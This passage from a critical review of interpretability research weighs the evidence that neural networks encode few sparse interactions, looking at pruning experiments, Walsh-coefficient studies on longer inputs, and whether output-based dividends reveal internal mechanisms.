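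The strong cancellation also matters for the proof, because Ren and colleagues' bound is useful only if η(k) is well above 1/n, or 0.1 for ten features. A net effect of 4% is below that. This percentage pools several orders and includes OR interactions, but if each high order cancels this strongly on its own, the bound barely constrains those orders.

Li and colleagues pruned parts of ten larger models, including four language models. Pruning that harmed performance removed about 35% of the generalisable interactions, while pruning that didn't removed about 10%. Here they counted an interaction as generalisable if another pre-trained model had it with the same sign. This criterion measures agreement between models, which can result from training on similar data.

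The extraction method also favours agreement between networks. When Li and colleagues compare two networks, they fit both sets of interactions together and add a penalty that is lower for shared ones. An interaction of size 2 that appears in both networks adds 6 to the quantity being minimised, while two interactions of size 2 in different groups, one in each network, add 8. The heavily pruned classifiers shared only about 10% of low-order strength with the originals, which suggests that the method doesn't create much agreement where there is none. But a collapsed network may have few interactions left to match, so two working networks trained for unrelated tasks would be a better comparison.

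In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately changed the interactions by training two copies of a network together from different starting weights and penalising interactions that the copies didn't share. VGG-16 and AlexNet trained this way kept their accuracy at higher pruning ratios. This is closer to causal evidence, but the penalty also makes the copies behave more alike in general. Penalising differences between the copies' outputs instead would show whether the interactions themselves matter.

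### Evidence from longer inputs

The papers above all come from Zhang's group. Kang, Butler and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion using Walsh coefficients and inputs of up to hundreds or thousands of words. For film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients did as well as their full tree models. Unlike a count of large dividends, their tests on held-out masks show how well a short list predicts the outputs.

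Few Walsh coefficients mean few dividends if the coefficients are of low order, but not always otherwise. A coefficient for three words contributes to at most eight dividends, so 200 such coefficients produce at most 1,600 dividends, whereas a text of 256 words has about 2.8 million groups of up to three words. The two approaches therefore support each other for low-order spectra.

The results from longer inputs don't support the claim that networks always encode only a few interactions, though. SPEX left about half of the variance unexplained on the longer DROP paragraphs. It may have missed some interactions, so this doesn't prove that the network encodes many. But so far, a short list of interactions that predicts most of the network's behaviour has been easier to find for sentiment than for questions that require several facts.

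### Masked outputs and internal mechanism

Even a perfect short list of interactions would not show how the network computes its answer. A program that stored the 1,024 outputs in a table would have the same dividends as the network without containing any ANDs. When the group writes that a network "encodes" an interaction, its evidence is the network's outputs on masked versions of an input.

The group partly accepts this. Li and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the roles of neurons, attention heads and other parts. They treat the network as a whole and describe logic equivalent to what it does. Ren and colleagues write that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network, and they list distinguishing memorisation from reasoning as an unsolved problem.

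This is a reasonable defence of dividends as a summary of behaviour, but it doesn't justify calling them the network's concepts, because many different mechanisms can have the same summary. To link a dividend to a mechanism, researchers would have to find a part of the network whose removal eliminates that dividend on many inputs and leaves the others mostly unchanged. The pruning experiments show that removing a module changes many interactions at once, but they don't match individual interactions to individual parts.
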